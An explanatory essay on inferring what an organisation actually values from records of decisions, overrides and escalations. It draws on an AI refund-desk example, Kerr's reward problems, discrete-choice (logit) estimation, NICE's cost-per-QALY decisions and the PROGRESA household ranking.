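# Inferring what an organisation values from its decisions, overrides and escalations

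## Stated objectives and the records of what is actually decided

Organisations state what they want in targets, policies and briefs, but their managers also make many small decisions that may not follow those documents. An analyst can infer an organisation's values from these decisions by looking at what people chose and what they gave up for it, then asking which priorities would explain the pattern. Economists have long done something similar with shoppers' purchases. This has become a practical problem for companies that hand work to AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence), because an agent has to trade one goal off against another, and the official documents often don't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

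A *stated objective* is a goal an organisation says it pursues, in a policy, brief, target or KPI (key performance indicator, a number management uses to judge performance). A *practised priority* is a trade-off that the organisation's decisions follow, whether or not anyone has stated it.

Suppose an online retailer of household goods runs its refund desk with an AI agent. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and the refund policy, and proposes a sum and a reply. A support manager approves, edits or rejects the proposal, and hard cases go to the finance department. The stated KPI is refund cost per order, which is the money refunded in a month divided by the number of orders. If the retailer refunds £22,000 on 10,000 orders, the KPI is £2.20. Managers could minimise it by refusing every refund they lawfully can, but they pay a little extra to long-standing customers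 and approve small claims unchecked because checking them costs more than paying. They are accepting a higher refund cost in exchange for loyalty and saved time, at rates that nobody has written down. Such a rate is a *trade-off weight*, and statistical methods can sometimes recover it from past choices.

### Why practice departs from the stated goal

Chris Argyris, a scholar of organisational behaviour, and Donald Schön named the two sides of this split in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*. According to the profile *Chris Argyris* on the education site infed, they held that people have two theories of action. The *espoused theory* is the one a person gives when asked how they would behave. The *theory-in-use* is the one that governs what they do, and it is mostly tacit, so people can sincerely describe the wrong one.

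Argyris and Schön's model of a theory-in-use has three parts: governing variables, which a person tries to keep within acceptable limits, the strategies for keeping them there, and the consequences that follow. A support manager might be watching refund cost, queue length and the number of angry calls. A generous refund raises the cost but reduces the other two. An observer can learn a good deal about her theory-in-use from which variable she first lets go beyond its limits, though she may never have put that theory into words. ALARA, an association for action research, describes theories-in-use as the ones "implied by our behaviour", which is why they can be inferred from a log of decisions instead of by asking.

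The idea also applies to whole organisations, but each member has only a partial picture of how the organisation works. The organisation's theory-in-use consists of those private pictures and whatever shared descriptions people have drawn up. Argyris and Schön also distinguish two responses to error. A retailer that finds its refund cost too high and adds more checks is correcting itself within its existing goal, which is single-loop learning. If it asks whether refund cost was the right goal and sets new "priorities and weightings of norms", that is double-loop learning. An estimate of practised priorities is useful mainly for double-loop learning. These concepts don't establish how often or how far espoused theory and theory-in-use diverge, however, and *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on his wider models.

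Argyris and Schön look for the gap between stated and actual objectives in how people think. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, attributes it to what the organisation rewards. People find out which activities earn rewards and do those, or at least pretend to. Official goals are little help because they are "purposely vague and general" (a phrase Kerr takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow) and don't rank one goal against another. Operative goals are harder to agree on because they include that ranking.

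One of Kerr's cases resembles the refund desk. The claims division of a large American insurer wanted to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained loudly, while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. Often the doctor's statement didn't make clear which of two procedures had taken place, and writing to ask would have lowered another measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal norm "When in doubt, pay it out!" Pay rises did little to counter it. Outstanding workers got 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and even grossly negligent workers got 3. But three absences or late arrivals in six months could cost a worker the whole rise, and Kerr writes that the firm got attendance as a result.

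Somebody who had only the division's payment records would conclude that the insurer valued generosity towards its policyholders. That would be right about the division's practice, since it did give up money to avoid complaints, but wrong about what anyone at the top wanted. A priority that an organisation follows in practice can be an accident of what it measures. The payment records would look the same in the opposite case, which Kerr allows for under the heading of hypocrisy, where the people who set the rewards are getting exactly the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public.

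Kerr argues mostly by illustration, and some of the illustrations are weaker evidence than they seem. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr gives no figure for a county with flat fees, and people who reach a competency hearing are not a random sample, so the fees may not explain the high rate.

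Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended the organisations that Kerr had mocked. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so. The retailer, likewise, may have set a refund-cost target because its managers talk to upset customers all day and tend to be generous. Its leaders want the target to offset that generosity, not to eliminate refunds. An agent that took the target at face value would then refund too little, while one that learned only from the managers' generosity might refund too much.

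### A measured gap

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, by Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull (2020), measured the gap for one kind of stated objective, the list of values on a company's website. The team collected the official values of more than 500 large organisations and scored each value as one divided by the number of values the company listed. Innovation scored 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. Unlisted values scored zero. The team then sorted the companies into 33 industries and ranked each one within its industry.

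To measure practice, they used more than 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. For each of nine common values, they measured how positively employees spoke about it. If half the employees who discussed integrity at a company did so positively, the company scored 50%. They then compared the two sets of rankings. All nine correlations were very weak, and four of them (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity) were negative.

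The study found only that companies that stress integrity more than their rivals do are not noticeably more likely to get good reviews for integrity. This doesn't show that companies act against their values, and the design doesn't measure how far any one company strays from its own statement. Glassdoor reviewers choose to write, and they report impressions rather than decisions. A company might also list collaboration because it is bad at it, or its staff might judge it more harshly because it promised collaboration.

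Corporate values also probably require the least commitment of any stated objective. A KPI has a number attached and often affects someone's bonus, so refund cost per order probably influences the retailer's managers more than "customer focus" on a web page does. This fits Kerr's complaint that measures influence behaviour too strongly.

### What the refund desk's log contains

A log of decisions is closer to practice than a review is. It consists of *decision records*, each of which describes the situation in one case, the options or the proposal, the decision, who made it and sometimes why. These records take several forms at a desk where an agent makes proposals and people review them.

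| Record | What happened | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A reviewer consents to the proposal, whether or not they examined it | The manager clicks "approve" on an £18 refund |
| Rejection | A reviewer turns the proposal down | The manager refuses a refund for a scorched pan |
| Correction | A reviewer changes the proposal, so the log shows what should have happened | An £8 credit becomes £20 |
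| Exception | The outcome departs from a written rule | A refund on day 34 of a 30-day returns window |
| Escalation | A reviewer passes the case to someone with more authority or knowledge instead of deciding it | A £900 claim goes to finance |

An *override* is any rejection or correction of what the system proposed. Exceptions can overlap with the other forms. If the agent proposes the day-34 refund and the manager clicks "approve", the entry is both an approval and an exception. If a log has no field for exceptions, the analyst has to find them by comparing each outcome with the policy in force that day.

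Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for such records. It is a draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, and one of its own scenarios is a refund case that a reviewer edits and then has to take to a second reviewer. The format keeps approval, rejection, override and escalation apart as separate events. It adds abstention, so that a reviewer's considered "I should not decide this" doesn't look like a timeout. (It uses "override" more narrowly, for a changed version that the reviewer then approves.) A correction at the retailer, with fields close to theirs, might read:

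| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | R-20417, 14 May 2026, 10:42 |
| Situation | £80 order, nine days late; customer for six years; third late parcel this year |
| Policy reference | Late delivery: credit of 10% of order value |
| Agent's proposal | £8 credit, standard apology |
| Reviewer | Support manager 07 |
| Decision | Correction |
| Change | Credit from £8 to £20; apology unchanged |
| Reason | "Third time since January. Don't want to lose her." |
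| Tag | Goodwill |
| Same decision, refined? | Yes |

The manager refunded £12 more than the policy called for, in the hope of keeping a customer. This is one observation of a trade-off between refund cost and loyalty, this time with a reason recorded. The entry leaves out whether the customer stayed and whether the manager would have gone to £30.

Shahid and colleagues include the last field to separate edits that refine the agent's decision from edits that replace it. If most edits are refinements, the agent is reaching the right decision but delivering it badly, whereas if most are replacements, its judgement is off, which needs a different repair. The two kinds of edit can be hard to tell apart. In their own sample record, the reviewer warms up the tone of a letter and adds a sentence saying that she has requested a goodwill credit, yet the flag marks the edit as the same decision. The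 credit matters more than the tone to anyone who wants to know what the organisation will pay for loyalty. The "yes" in the retailer's entry is open to the same doubt.

### The "decision traces" claim

Much of that entry wouldn't exist without the agent. If a manager had handled the complaint herself, she would have typed £20 into the refund system, and there would be no £8 proposal to compare it with. Interest in such records grew in 2025 and 2026 in large part because, when an agent proposes first, the record shows whether a person disagreed. Bennett and Voss, who work for Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, describe the proposal as a structured prior and the person's response as a signal of judgement. They say people won't write up their reasoning, but this signal doesn't require them to.

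Investors make the boldest version of the claim. In December 2025 Ashu Garg and Jaya Gupta of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital published an essay on what they call *decision traces*: records of which exceptions applied, which precedent mattered, and who approved what and why. Foundation Capital's follow-up, *Context graphs, one month in*, says that business software stores outcomes but loses the reasoning behind them. Traces gathered over time would form a *context graph*, a searchable map of how an organisation decides in practice rather than how its process documents say it should. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (Kumar, 2026) uses the term for a live model of tasks, contracts and people that triggers alerts, not for a record of human judgement.

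The firms making these claims have a commercial interest in them. Foundation Capital names five of its own portfolio companies as building context graphs, and Arize sells a product that collects the traces. The claims may still be true, but the evidence so far is thin. Bennett and Voss describe a loop in which a reviewer rejects a supplier because its quotes always overrun by 30 to 40%, the same pattern appears across eight requests, and engineers then adjust the agent. The supplier is hypothetical, and they concede that the full loop has not yet been demonstrated.

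Foundation Capital itself says the most common objection is that a log can't capture why a decision was made. Garg largely agrees. A system can record the policy applied, the evidence consulted, the exception and the approver, but the reasons have to be inferred from patterns over time. In an interview with Ramp (2026), Gupta adds that a person may reject a model's output because they have context that the model lacks. In that case, the rejection needn't reflect a difference in priorities.

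Garg's example of what the traces would preserve is the rule of thumb that healthcare companies always get an extra 10% because their procurement cycles are brutal. He says this policy reflects hard-won experience, and that an agent that ignores it "isn't smarter, it's just wrong". He may be right, but "When in doubt, pay it out!" would have left the same sort of trace in the insurer's files, a consistent habit that new staff picked up. From a log of choices and approvals alone, a reader can't tell whether a habit came from experience or from a badly designed incentive. Shahid and colleagues are more careful, warning against treating overrides as ground truth because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased, rushed or bound by local practice.

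Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* disputes that the investors have found an unoccupied field, since several older disciplines have been building parts of such a graph for decades. Process mining, which uses event logs to reconstruct how work actually flowed, was on the market by 2011, and tools for reviewing IT incidents already record who escalated to whom and on what reasoning. On this view, the traces exist but are scattered across systems. Forrester grants that it is new to make the reasoning behind decisions searchable alongside the older maps of systems and their owners. The hard part is keeping the traces accurate and knowing which precedents are out of date. Foundation Capital also raises the problem of outdated precedents, citing a three-year-old pricing exception made under a previous finance chief.

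Forrester also points out that many of the most important decisions, including credit overrides and pricing exceptions, are made in phone calls and corridor conversations. This problem is harder to solve through engineering than the first. At the refund desk, for example, someone in finance might phone a support manager and ask them to go easy on a particular customer. The log would then show a generous refund but no reason for it.

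## Estimating trade-offs from past decisions

An analyst can use several hundred entries in the refund desk's log, with varied sums and customers, to estimate the amount at which managers start to refuse and how much that amount varies by type of customer. A single entry, such as the credit raised from £8 to £20, isn't enough to estimate a trade-off weight because it doesn't show the most the manager would have given.

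*The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975), by the economist Daniel McFadden, sets out a method for doing this with a whole organisation. The analyst looks for a criterion such that the organisation "behaves as if it were following this decision rule". Such a rule is an *implied criterion*. Because the claim is only "as if", nobody at the retailer has to hold the rule consciously or recognise it when an analyst describes it. It may be that no single person follows it, since several managers with different habits can produce a log that one rule sums up fairly well. An implied criterion only summarises what people did, unlike Argyris and Schön's theory-in-use, which is supposed to be in their heads. Identifying an implied criterion also doesn't endorse it, since even the insurance clerks who paid whenever they were in doubt had one.

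### How the model works

Economists analyse choices between separate options, such as approving or rejecting a refund, with *discrete-choice models*, which estimate the probability of each option. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) surveys the main versions.

The model gives each option a score, called its utility. The part that the analyst can explain, *V*, is a weighted sum of factors recorded in the log, such as the cost of the refund and whether the customer is long-standing. Only the difference between the options' scores affects the choice, so the analyst can set the score for rejection to zero and work with the score for approval alone.

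The log never records everything that influenced the reviewer, such as the tone of the complaint, the reviewer's mood or a phone call from finance, so the model adds a random error to each score. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of error in 1927, assuming that a person judges by a slightly different scale each time. McFadden points out that Thurstone's model is formally equivalent to one in which the analyst picks people at random, each with fixed preferences. Economists found that version easier to accept. Because the two are equivalent, one inconsistent manager and several consistent managers who disagree with each other can produce the same log.

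The reviewer then picks whichever option has the higher total. The probability of approval is therefore the probability that the errors don't overturn the difference in *V*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model. If they follow the distribution that McFadden calls Weibull (most textbooks now say Gumbel), it is the logit model, which has a simple formula:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−V)

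*V* is the logarithm of the odds of approval, where the odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection.

The last step is to find the weights, which analysts usually do by *maximum likelihood*. They try different weights and keep the ones under which the decisions in the log would have been most probable. Suppose that the retailer also has an American site, where refunds are in dollars, and that the best-fitting equation there is:

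log-odds of approval = 0.5 − 0.02 × cost in dollars + 0.8 if the customer is long-standing

In three entries from its log, a reviewer approved $20 for a new customer, rejected $60 for a new customer and approved $60 for a long-standing one. The equation gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.52, 0.67 and 0.52, so the chance of seeing all three, called the likelihood, is about 0.18. If the analyst removes the 0.8 weight for loyalty and changes nothing else, the likelihood falls to about 0.12, so the version with the weight accounts for these entries better. A computer makes the same comparison over the whole log and every possible set of weights. For the logit model, the likelihood has only one peak, so the search doesn't get stuck on a second-best answer.

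### What $40 of loyalty means

Under this equation, a new customer's claim has an even chance of approval at $25, because 0.5 − 0.02 × 25 is zero. A long-standing customer's claim has an even chance at $65, which is $40 higher (0.8 divided by 0.02). Reviewers at the American site therefore act as if long-standing status were worth $40 of refund.

This means that a loyal customer's claim can be $40 larger than a new customer's and have the same chance of approval. For example, an $80 claim from a loyal customer and a $40 claim from a new one both have a chance of about 43%. The $40 isn't necessarily what the retailer thinks a loyal customer is worth, because reviewers may simply believe that long-standing customers' complaints are more often honest.

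A trade-off weight has to be a ratio of coefficients, because the size of each coefficient also depends on how random the decisions are. Thurstone's formula divides the difference between two options' scores by the spread of the errors, and the analyst observes only the result. A second team of reviewers with the same priorities but twice as much randomness in their decisions would have coefficients half the size (0.25, −0.01 and 0.4). Dividing 0.4 by 0.01 still gives $40, because the spread cancels out, but someone who compared 0.8 with 0.4 would wrongly conclude that the second team cares half as much about loyalty.

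A ratio of two estimates is also less precise than it looks. Suppose the standard errors (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) are 0.004 on the cost coefficient and 0.25 on the loyalty coefficient, and the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. Both coefficients would be clearly different from zero, but an approximate 95% confidence interval for the $40 would run from about $11 to $69. The log is therefore not nearly enough evidence for an agent to treat $40 as the retailer's exact rate.

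The logit formula can give wrong probabilities when there are more than two options and some are nearly identical. McFadden illustrates this with people who choose a pony half the time and a bicycle half the time. If someone adds a second bicycle in another colour, the pony should keep its half, but the formula gives each option a third. The same problem arises when a refund desk offers cash and two nearly identical kinds of store credit. Estimates will also generally be wrong if the analyst takes 200 approvals and 200 rejections from a log in which approvals are far more common and doesn't reweight the cases.

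### Freeways in California

McFadden's work on the method began in 1965 when, according to Econlib, one of his graduate students at Berkeley asked for help with thesis data on where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways. In his survey, McFadden credits a problem of Phoebe Cottingham's. He finished the work in 1968, well after the thesis was done. Freeway routing suits the method because planners choose one of several possible routes, and the costs of the rejected routes are often on file.

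In the empirical half of *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) applied the method to how the California Division of Highways chose routes. He tested what form of benefit-cost calculation the bureau used, how it implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced its choices.

All three can be framed as questions about coefficients. If planners gave a dollar of indirect cost, such as disruption to a neighbourhood, the same weight as a dollar of construction, the ratio of the indirect-cost coefficient to the construction-cost coefficient would be 1. If they ignored indirect costs, the ratio would be close to 0. Even if a planning manual requires indirect costs to count in full, an analyst needs the planners' choices to check whether they did. To test for political influence, the analyst can add a variable for, say, local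 opposition and check whether it helps predict the route once the costs are in the model.

Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, studied California's high-speed rail line, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. They estimated how strongly support responded to the economic gains projected for each voter's area. They also compared the proposed network with alternative designs and inferred that the planners had a strong preference for political support. Planners are unlikely to write that down as a criterion, so the choice of route may be the best evidence of it. The inference depends on the researchers' model of what each alternative would have delivered, and the planners may have expected different results.

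### A published threshold and the decisions made under it

Unlike the refund desk, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for the health service in England, publishes a rate that an estimate can be checked against. It measures benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. If a new drug costs £50,000 more than the existing treatment and adds two QALYs, its *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* (ICER) is £25,000 per QALY.

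For years NICE's stated range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. It would normally recommend a treatment below £20,000, and above £30,000 its committees needed an increasingly strong case on other grounds, such as innovation or extending the lives of dying patients. An approval at £40,000 therefore didn't break the rule. But if NICE's decisions matched its stated range, the probability of approval should have fallen below 50% somewhere between £20,000 and £30,000.

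Devlin and Parkin (2003; journal version 2004) made an early test in *Does NICE have a cost effectiveness threshold*. They collected the decisions that NICE had published by May 2002 and fitted logit models to the 33 with usable figures, of which only seven were rejections. No clean cut-off separated acceptances from rejections. NICE had rejected a cytology technology at £1,100 and accepted the obesity drug orlistat at £46,000. With the ICER as the only variable, acceptance and rejection were equally likely at about £57,000, though the effect of the ICER was not statistically significant. In their preferred model, which also included the uncertainty of the evidence, the number of people with the condition and whether another treatment existed, that point was about £35,000 to £40,000.

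*The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions* (Dakin, Devlin and colleagues, 2014) used a far larger sample: 763 decisions from 229 appraisals published by the end of 2011. About 430 of these had a usable ICER for a treatment that was more expensive and more effective than the alternative.

| Cost per QALY | Decisions | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £20,000 | 182 | 167 (92%) |
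| £20,000–£30,000 | 61 | 50 (82%) |
| Above £30,000 | 184 | 70 (38%) |

NICE usually recommended treatments whose incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) fell within its stated range, and it recommended more than a third of those above it. Using five logit models, Dakin and colleagues estimated that NICE was equally likely to accept or reject a treatment at an ICER between £39,000 and £44,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Healthcare Economist (2015) quotes the same figures from the journal version. The ICER alone correctly classified 82% of decisions, compared with 67% for always guessing acceptance. It correctly identified 93% of acceptances but only 59% of rejections.

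The division used to get $40 for loyalty also works here. In one of the fuller models, being a cancer treatment multiplied the odds of approval by 3.1, while each extra £1,000 per QALY multiplied them by 0.925. Taking logarithms and dividing gives about £14,000, so committees acted as if they would pay £14,000 more per QALY for a cancer treatment than for one in the reference group of diseases. This estimate could be anywhere from about £1,000 to £27,000 based on the 95% interval for the cancer effect alone, and that effect was not significant in a model with fewer variables.

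Over the period, what NICE said about its threshold moved from an unwritten £30,000, to a range of £20,000 to £30,000, to frequent mention of £20,000, but Dakin and colleagues found no significant change in how it decided. In January 2009 NICE introduced a policy that favoured treatments at the end of life. The share of cancer treatments it recommended fell from 75% before that date to 46% after it, although one might expect the policy to help cancer drugs. Dakin and colleagues suggest that the policy may have formalised what committees were already doing. The cancer treatments that NICE considered after 2009 may also have been worse value.

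### How much of the gap is real

Dakin and colleagues are cautious about concluding that NICE valued a QALY at £40,000, rather than the £20,000 to £30,000 it claimed, because any influence their models missed would push the estimate up. If a committee approves a £45,000 drug because it is the first treatment for a desperate condition, and the dataset has no good measure of desperation, the approval will look like a willingness to pay £45,000 for ordinary health gains. The estimates fit this explanation. Devlin and Parkin's fell by around £20,000 as they added variables, and Dakin and colleagues' fell from £43,949 to £39,417. *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs* (2026) found that NICE was more likely to recommend drugs whose trials had a low risk of bias, which neither of the earlier studies measured.

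The analysts also had to decide which ICER the committee had believed. For multiple sclerosis, NICE's guidance on beta interferon gave figures from £35,000 to £339,000, and Devlin and Parkin used the midpoint, £187,000. In the later dataset, 45% of the decisions with usable ICERs had at least two that might have mattered. Dakin and colleagues drew one at random for each decision, fitted the model, and repeated the process 100 times. They estimate that difficulty identifying the right ICER may explain around two-thirds of the decisions their model got wrong. A refund log records price more cleanly but has the same weakness wherever the reviewer relied on a figure that isn't in the log.

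A consortium of pharmaceutical companies funded the 2014 study. Companies that sell to the health service would prefer NICE to have a high threshold, though the earlier study, which had no such funding, had results in the same direction.

The stated range has since risen to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The government decided on the increase, NICE announced it in December 2025, and NICE's committees began using the new range in April 2026. NICE says the new range applies to technology appraisals, including those already under way, but not to treatments for ultra-rare diseases, where the range is £100,000 to £300,000. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result.

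Even the top of the new range is below the inferred £39,000 to £44,000, but that estimate describes decisions up to 2011, and practice seems to have changed since. ABPI's *NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis* (2025), from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body, covers 2010 to 2024 and concludes that committees increasingly applied thresholds towards the lower end of £20,000 to £30,000. *Evolving cost effectiveness thresholds at NICE*, a 2026 conference abstract, also found that thresholds fell in real terms for most appraisals, although committees in effect accepted up to about £50,000 for some severe conditions. Part of the difference could be due to method, because the threshold a committee applies to one drug isn't the same quantity as the point at which approval and rejection are equally likely across hundreds of drugs. Still, an agent that had learned NICE's priorities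 from the older decisions would probably be too generous today.

None of these figures shows what the threshold should be. In *Methods for the estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence cost-effectiveness threshold*, Karl Claxton and colleagues used health service spending and death rates to estimate that the service was producing a QALY for about £12,936 at the margin. If that is right, a drug approved at £40,000 per QALY displaces roughly three times as much health as it provides. The criterion implied by past decisions would then accurately describe a practice that reduces health overall.

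### When the fitted rule does better than the people

Costly habits are one reason for an agent not to copy past decisions, and random variation is another. When decisions vary randomly, the criterion they imply can give better results than the decisions themselves. Edward Bowman, a management scholar, argued this in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963). He fitted rules to managers' past decisions about production and staffing, and found that following the rules could have cost less than the decisions did. His explanation was that experienced managers respond to the right things and are about right on average, but vary too much from one occasion to the next. A fitted rule follows their average response without that variation.

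Suppose the ideal credit for a certain complaint is £20, and a support manager pays £16 on half her days and £28 on the other half, an average of £22. If the harm from a wrong credit grows with the square of the error, she causes 16 units of harm per case on the £16 days and 64 on the £28 days, an average of 40. A rule that always pays £22 causes 4. The rule keeps her £2 bias but removes her inconsistency, which accounts for the other 36 units.

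This works only if the variation is random. If she paid £28 to the customers whose parcels had arrived broken as well as late, and the log has no field for breakage, her decisions were better than the rule, which can't take breakage into account. Bowman could compare costs to find out whether the decisions or the rule did better. The retailer would need to know whether its customers stayed, which its log doesn't record.

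The retailer could instead ask its managers how much weight they give to loyalty. Psychologists have tested such answers with *policy capturing*, in which people judge a series of cases and the researcher infers their weights by regression, then compares these with the weights they stated. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people tend to overstate how much they use minor factors and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. A manager who says she considers eight factors may be deciding almost entirely on two. But people may have more insight than this suggests. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported in 1989 that many students could recognise their own inferred weights among other people's, even though they might not have been able to state them.

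In 2004 NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, and the economist Anthony Culyer described a curve on which the risk of NICE rejecting a treatment would turn upwards at £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY and again at £25,000 to £35,000. Dakin and colleagues found that data on NICE's decisions didn't support those points, and that rejections rose most noticeably at around £27,500 and £47,500. They also mention an experiment in which severity of illness and the lack of other therapies influenced committee members' judgements of hypothetical treatments. Neither factor had a significant effect on the actual decisions. This difference may not mean that the members misjudge what influences them, because only 14 of the decisions in the regressions concerned a condition with no other treatment, and the severity measure was an average for a whole category of disease.

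### Whether the fitted rule is the real one

A rule can predict decisions well without being the rule that produced them. At the refund desk, long-standing customers may know from experience to attach a photograph of the damage, and reviewers may be responding to the photograph. If the log doesn't record photographs, the model will attribute their effect to loyalty. The $40 estimate would still predict the old decisions, but an agent that used it would depart from what the reviewers would have done, by paying loyal customers who send no photograph and refusing new customers who send one.

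The form of the rule can be wrong as well as its contents. A weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can always make up for a lack of another. Dakin and colleagues considered an alternative in which NICE first asks whether a treatment works and considers its cost only if it does. They fitted the weighted sum mainly because they could observe only the final verdict, not the steps before it. Yet 21% of the 763 decisions seem to have rested on clinical grounds or a lack of evidence, with no role for cost. If the refund desk never pays for a pan that the customer scorched, however small the claim, then an equation that gives a $2 claim for such a pan a fair chance of approval misrepresents the desk's practice.

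High accuracy does little to rule out these errors. The five models in the 2014 study classified between 82% and 87% of decisions correctly, but their estimates of the even-odds point differed by up to £4,500. Dakin and colleagues had too few decisions to hold any back for testing, so they scored the models on the decisions used to fit them, and they warn that this may overstate the models' accuracy. In a more extreme case, Devlin and Parkin included nearly all their variables at once, and the model fitted the outcomes perfectly but gave coefficients of bizarre size and sign. When there are only a few rejections, some combination of variables will separate them from the approvals by chance.

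The retailer can improve its estimate with two inexpensive checks. It can fit the rule to ten months of decisions and test it on the next two, which would show whether the rule was overfitted. This wouldn't reveal the photograph problem, because loyal customers would still be the ones who send photographs. To check for that, the retailer could show reviewers pairs of invented claims that differ only in how long the customer has been with the firm. If the $40 effect disappears, loyalty was a proxy for something else. Reviewers may be more generous with invented money, but this should affect the difference between two invented claims less than the amount awarded for either.

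A policy change, such as NICE's new range, provides another test. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, a 2026 conference abstract, looked at guidance from the year before the change. It found that committees justified their positions by the wording of NICE's manual and didn't start accepting higher ICERs once the increase had been announced. It predicts that they will do so from April 2026. If they do, the written range influences decisions, whatever the older estimates implied. If they don't, the committees were probably following some other rule that happened to fit the manual's wording.

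## Telling values apart from beliefs and skill

A reviewer's decision on a claim depends on what she wants, what she expects to happen if she pays or refuses it, and how well she can judge it. The log contains only the decision. Many combinations of wants, expectations and skill fit the same entries, and more entries of the same kind won't show which combination is right, because each predicts them equally well.

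In the logit model for the retailer's American site, the even-odds point was $25 for new customers and $65 for long-standing ones. Suppose the only reason to pay a doubtful claim is to keep the profit on later purchases that a refusal would lose, and that refunding a new customer keeps $25 of that profit on average. The correct interpretation of the $40 difference then depends on how much profit refunding a long-standing customer keeps.

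| Profit kept by refunding a long-standing customer | Even-odds point | Paid per dollar kept | Compared with new customers ($1.00 per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $65 | $2.60 | Favoured |
| $65 | $65 | $1.00 | Treated alike |
| $85 | $65 | $0.76 | Favoured less |

The profit in the table is the extra profit that results from giving the refund, not the customer's total spending. A refund to someone who buys $500 of goods a year and would have kept buying after a refusal adds no profit. In the middle row, refunds to long-standing customers bring in $40 more than refunds to new ones, so the $40 premium shows no special regard for long-standing customers. In the bottom row they bring in $60 more, so reviewers who pay long-standing customers only $40 more are favouring new customers.

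The bottom row also assumes that reviewers know the true figure. If they think a refund to a long-standing customer keeps $65 when it keeps $85, they are treating everyone alike but are mistaken about a fact. An agent that has the right figure should pay long-standing customers up to $85 if the reviewers were mistaken, but stay at $65 if the retailer prefers to spend its money on winning new customers.

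### Estimating who benefits

The arithmetic above needs a figure for what each refund achieves, and a decision log doesn't contain one. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) take such figures from an experiment and work out which priorities would justify an observed ranking. Their example is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. Officials ranked households by a poverty score, and indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones. This could be because officials favoured them or because the money did more for them.

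Of the 506 villages in the PROGRESA evaluation, administrators chose 320 at random to start in 1998 and left the other 186 until 2000, so comparing the two groups shows the money's effect. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that effect on consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days, and let each estimate vary with the household's characteristics. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and cut sick days by 0.165 per child, with little effect on schooling. Consumption rose more for indigenous households.

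The next step is to write down what paying household *i* is worth from the point of view of whoever drew up the ranking:

value of paying household *i* = *w* × (*b*₁ × gain₁ + *b*₂ × gain₂ + *b*₃ × gain₃ + *a*)

Here *w* is the weight on the household, which depends on characteristics such as its income. Each *b* is the weight on one of the three outcomes, and *a* is the value of paying the household regardless of the outcomes. A manager who refunds a customer simply because the retailer was at fault is acting on something like *a*. Björkegren and colleagues estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, as in the logit model, but from a ranking of 7,767 households instead of yes-or-no decisions. The likelihood is the chance that the top household would rank above all the others, multiplied by the chance that the next one would rank above all those below it, and so on down the list.

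The method also assumes that at least one characteristic affects a household's gains but not how much officials care about that household. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without it, an analyst could attribute the whole ranking to favouritism and none of it to the gains. Björkegren and colleagues use details of a household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. These details changed what the money achieved, but officials are unlikely to have cared about them for their own sake. At the refund desk, owning a coffee machine that takes the retailer's own capsules might serve the same purpose, because it makes later purchases more likely and managers presumably don't favour customers for owning one.

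### What the PROGRESA ranking implies

The estimates below are in logarithms, so zero means a characteristic makes no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents about which households should receive such transfers.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied weight on the household | Weight among surveyed residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
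| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

Being indigenous raised a household's priority, but reconciling the ranking with the gains implies that an indigenous household received only about 84% of the weight of an otherwise identical non-indigenous one (95% interval roughly 80% to 96%). If officials had weighted every household equally and ranked them by what the money would achieve, the priority for being indigenous would have been 1.987, more than three times what it was. The gains explain much less of the priority given to other characteristics, and the ranking does imply extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households.

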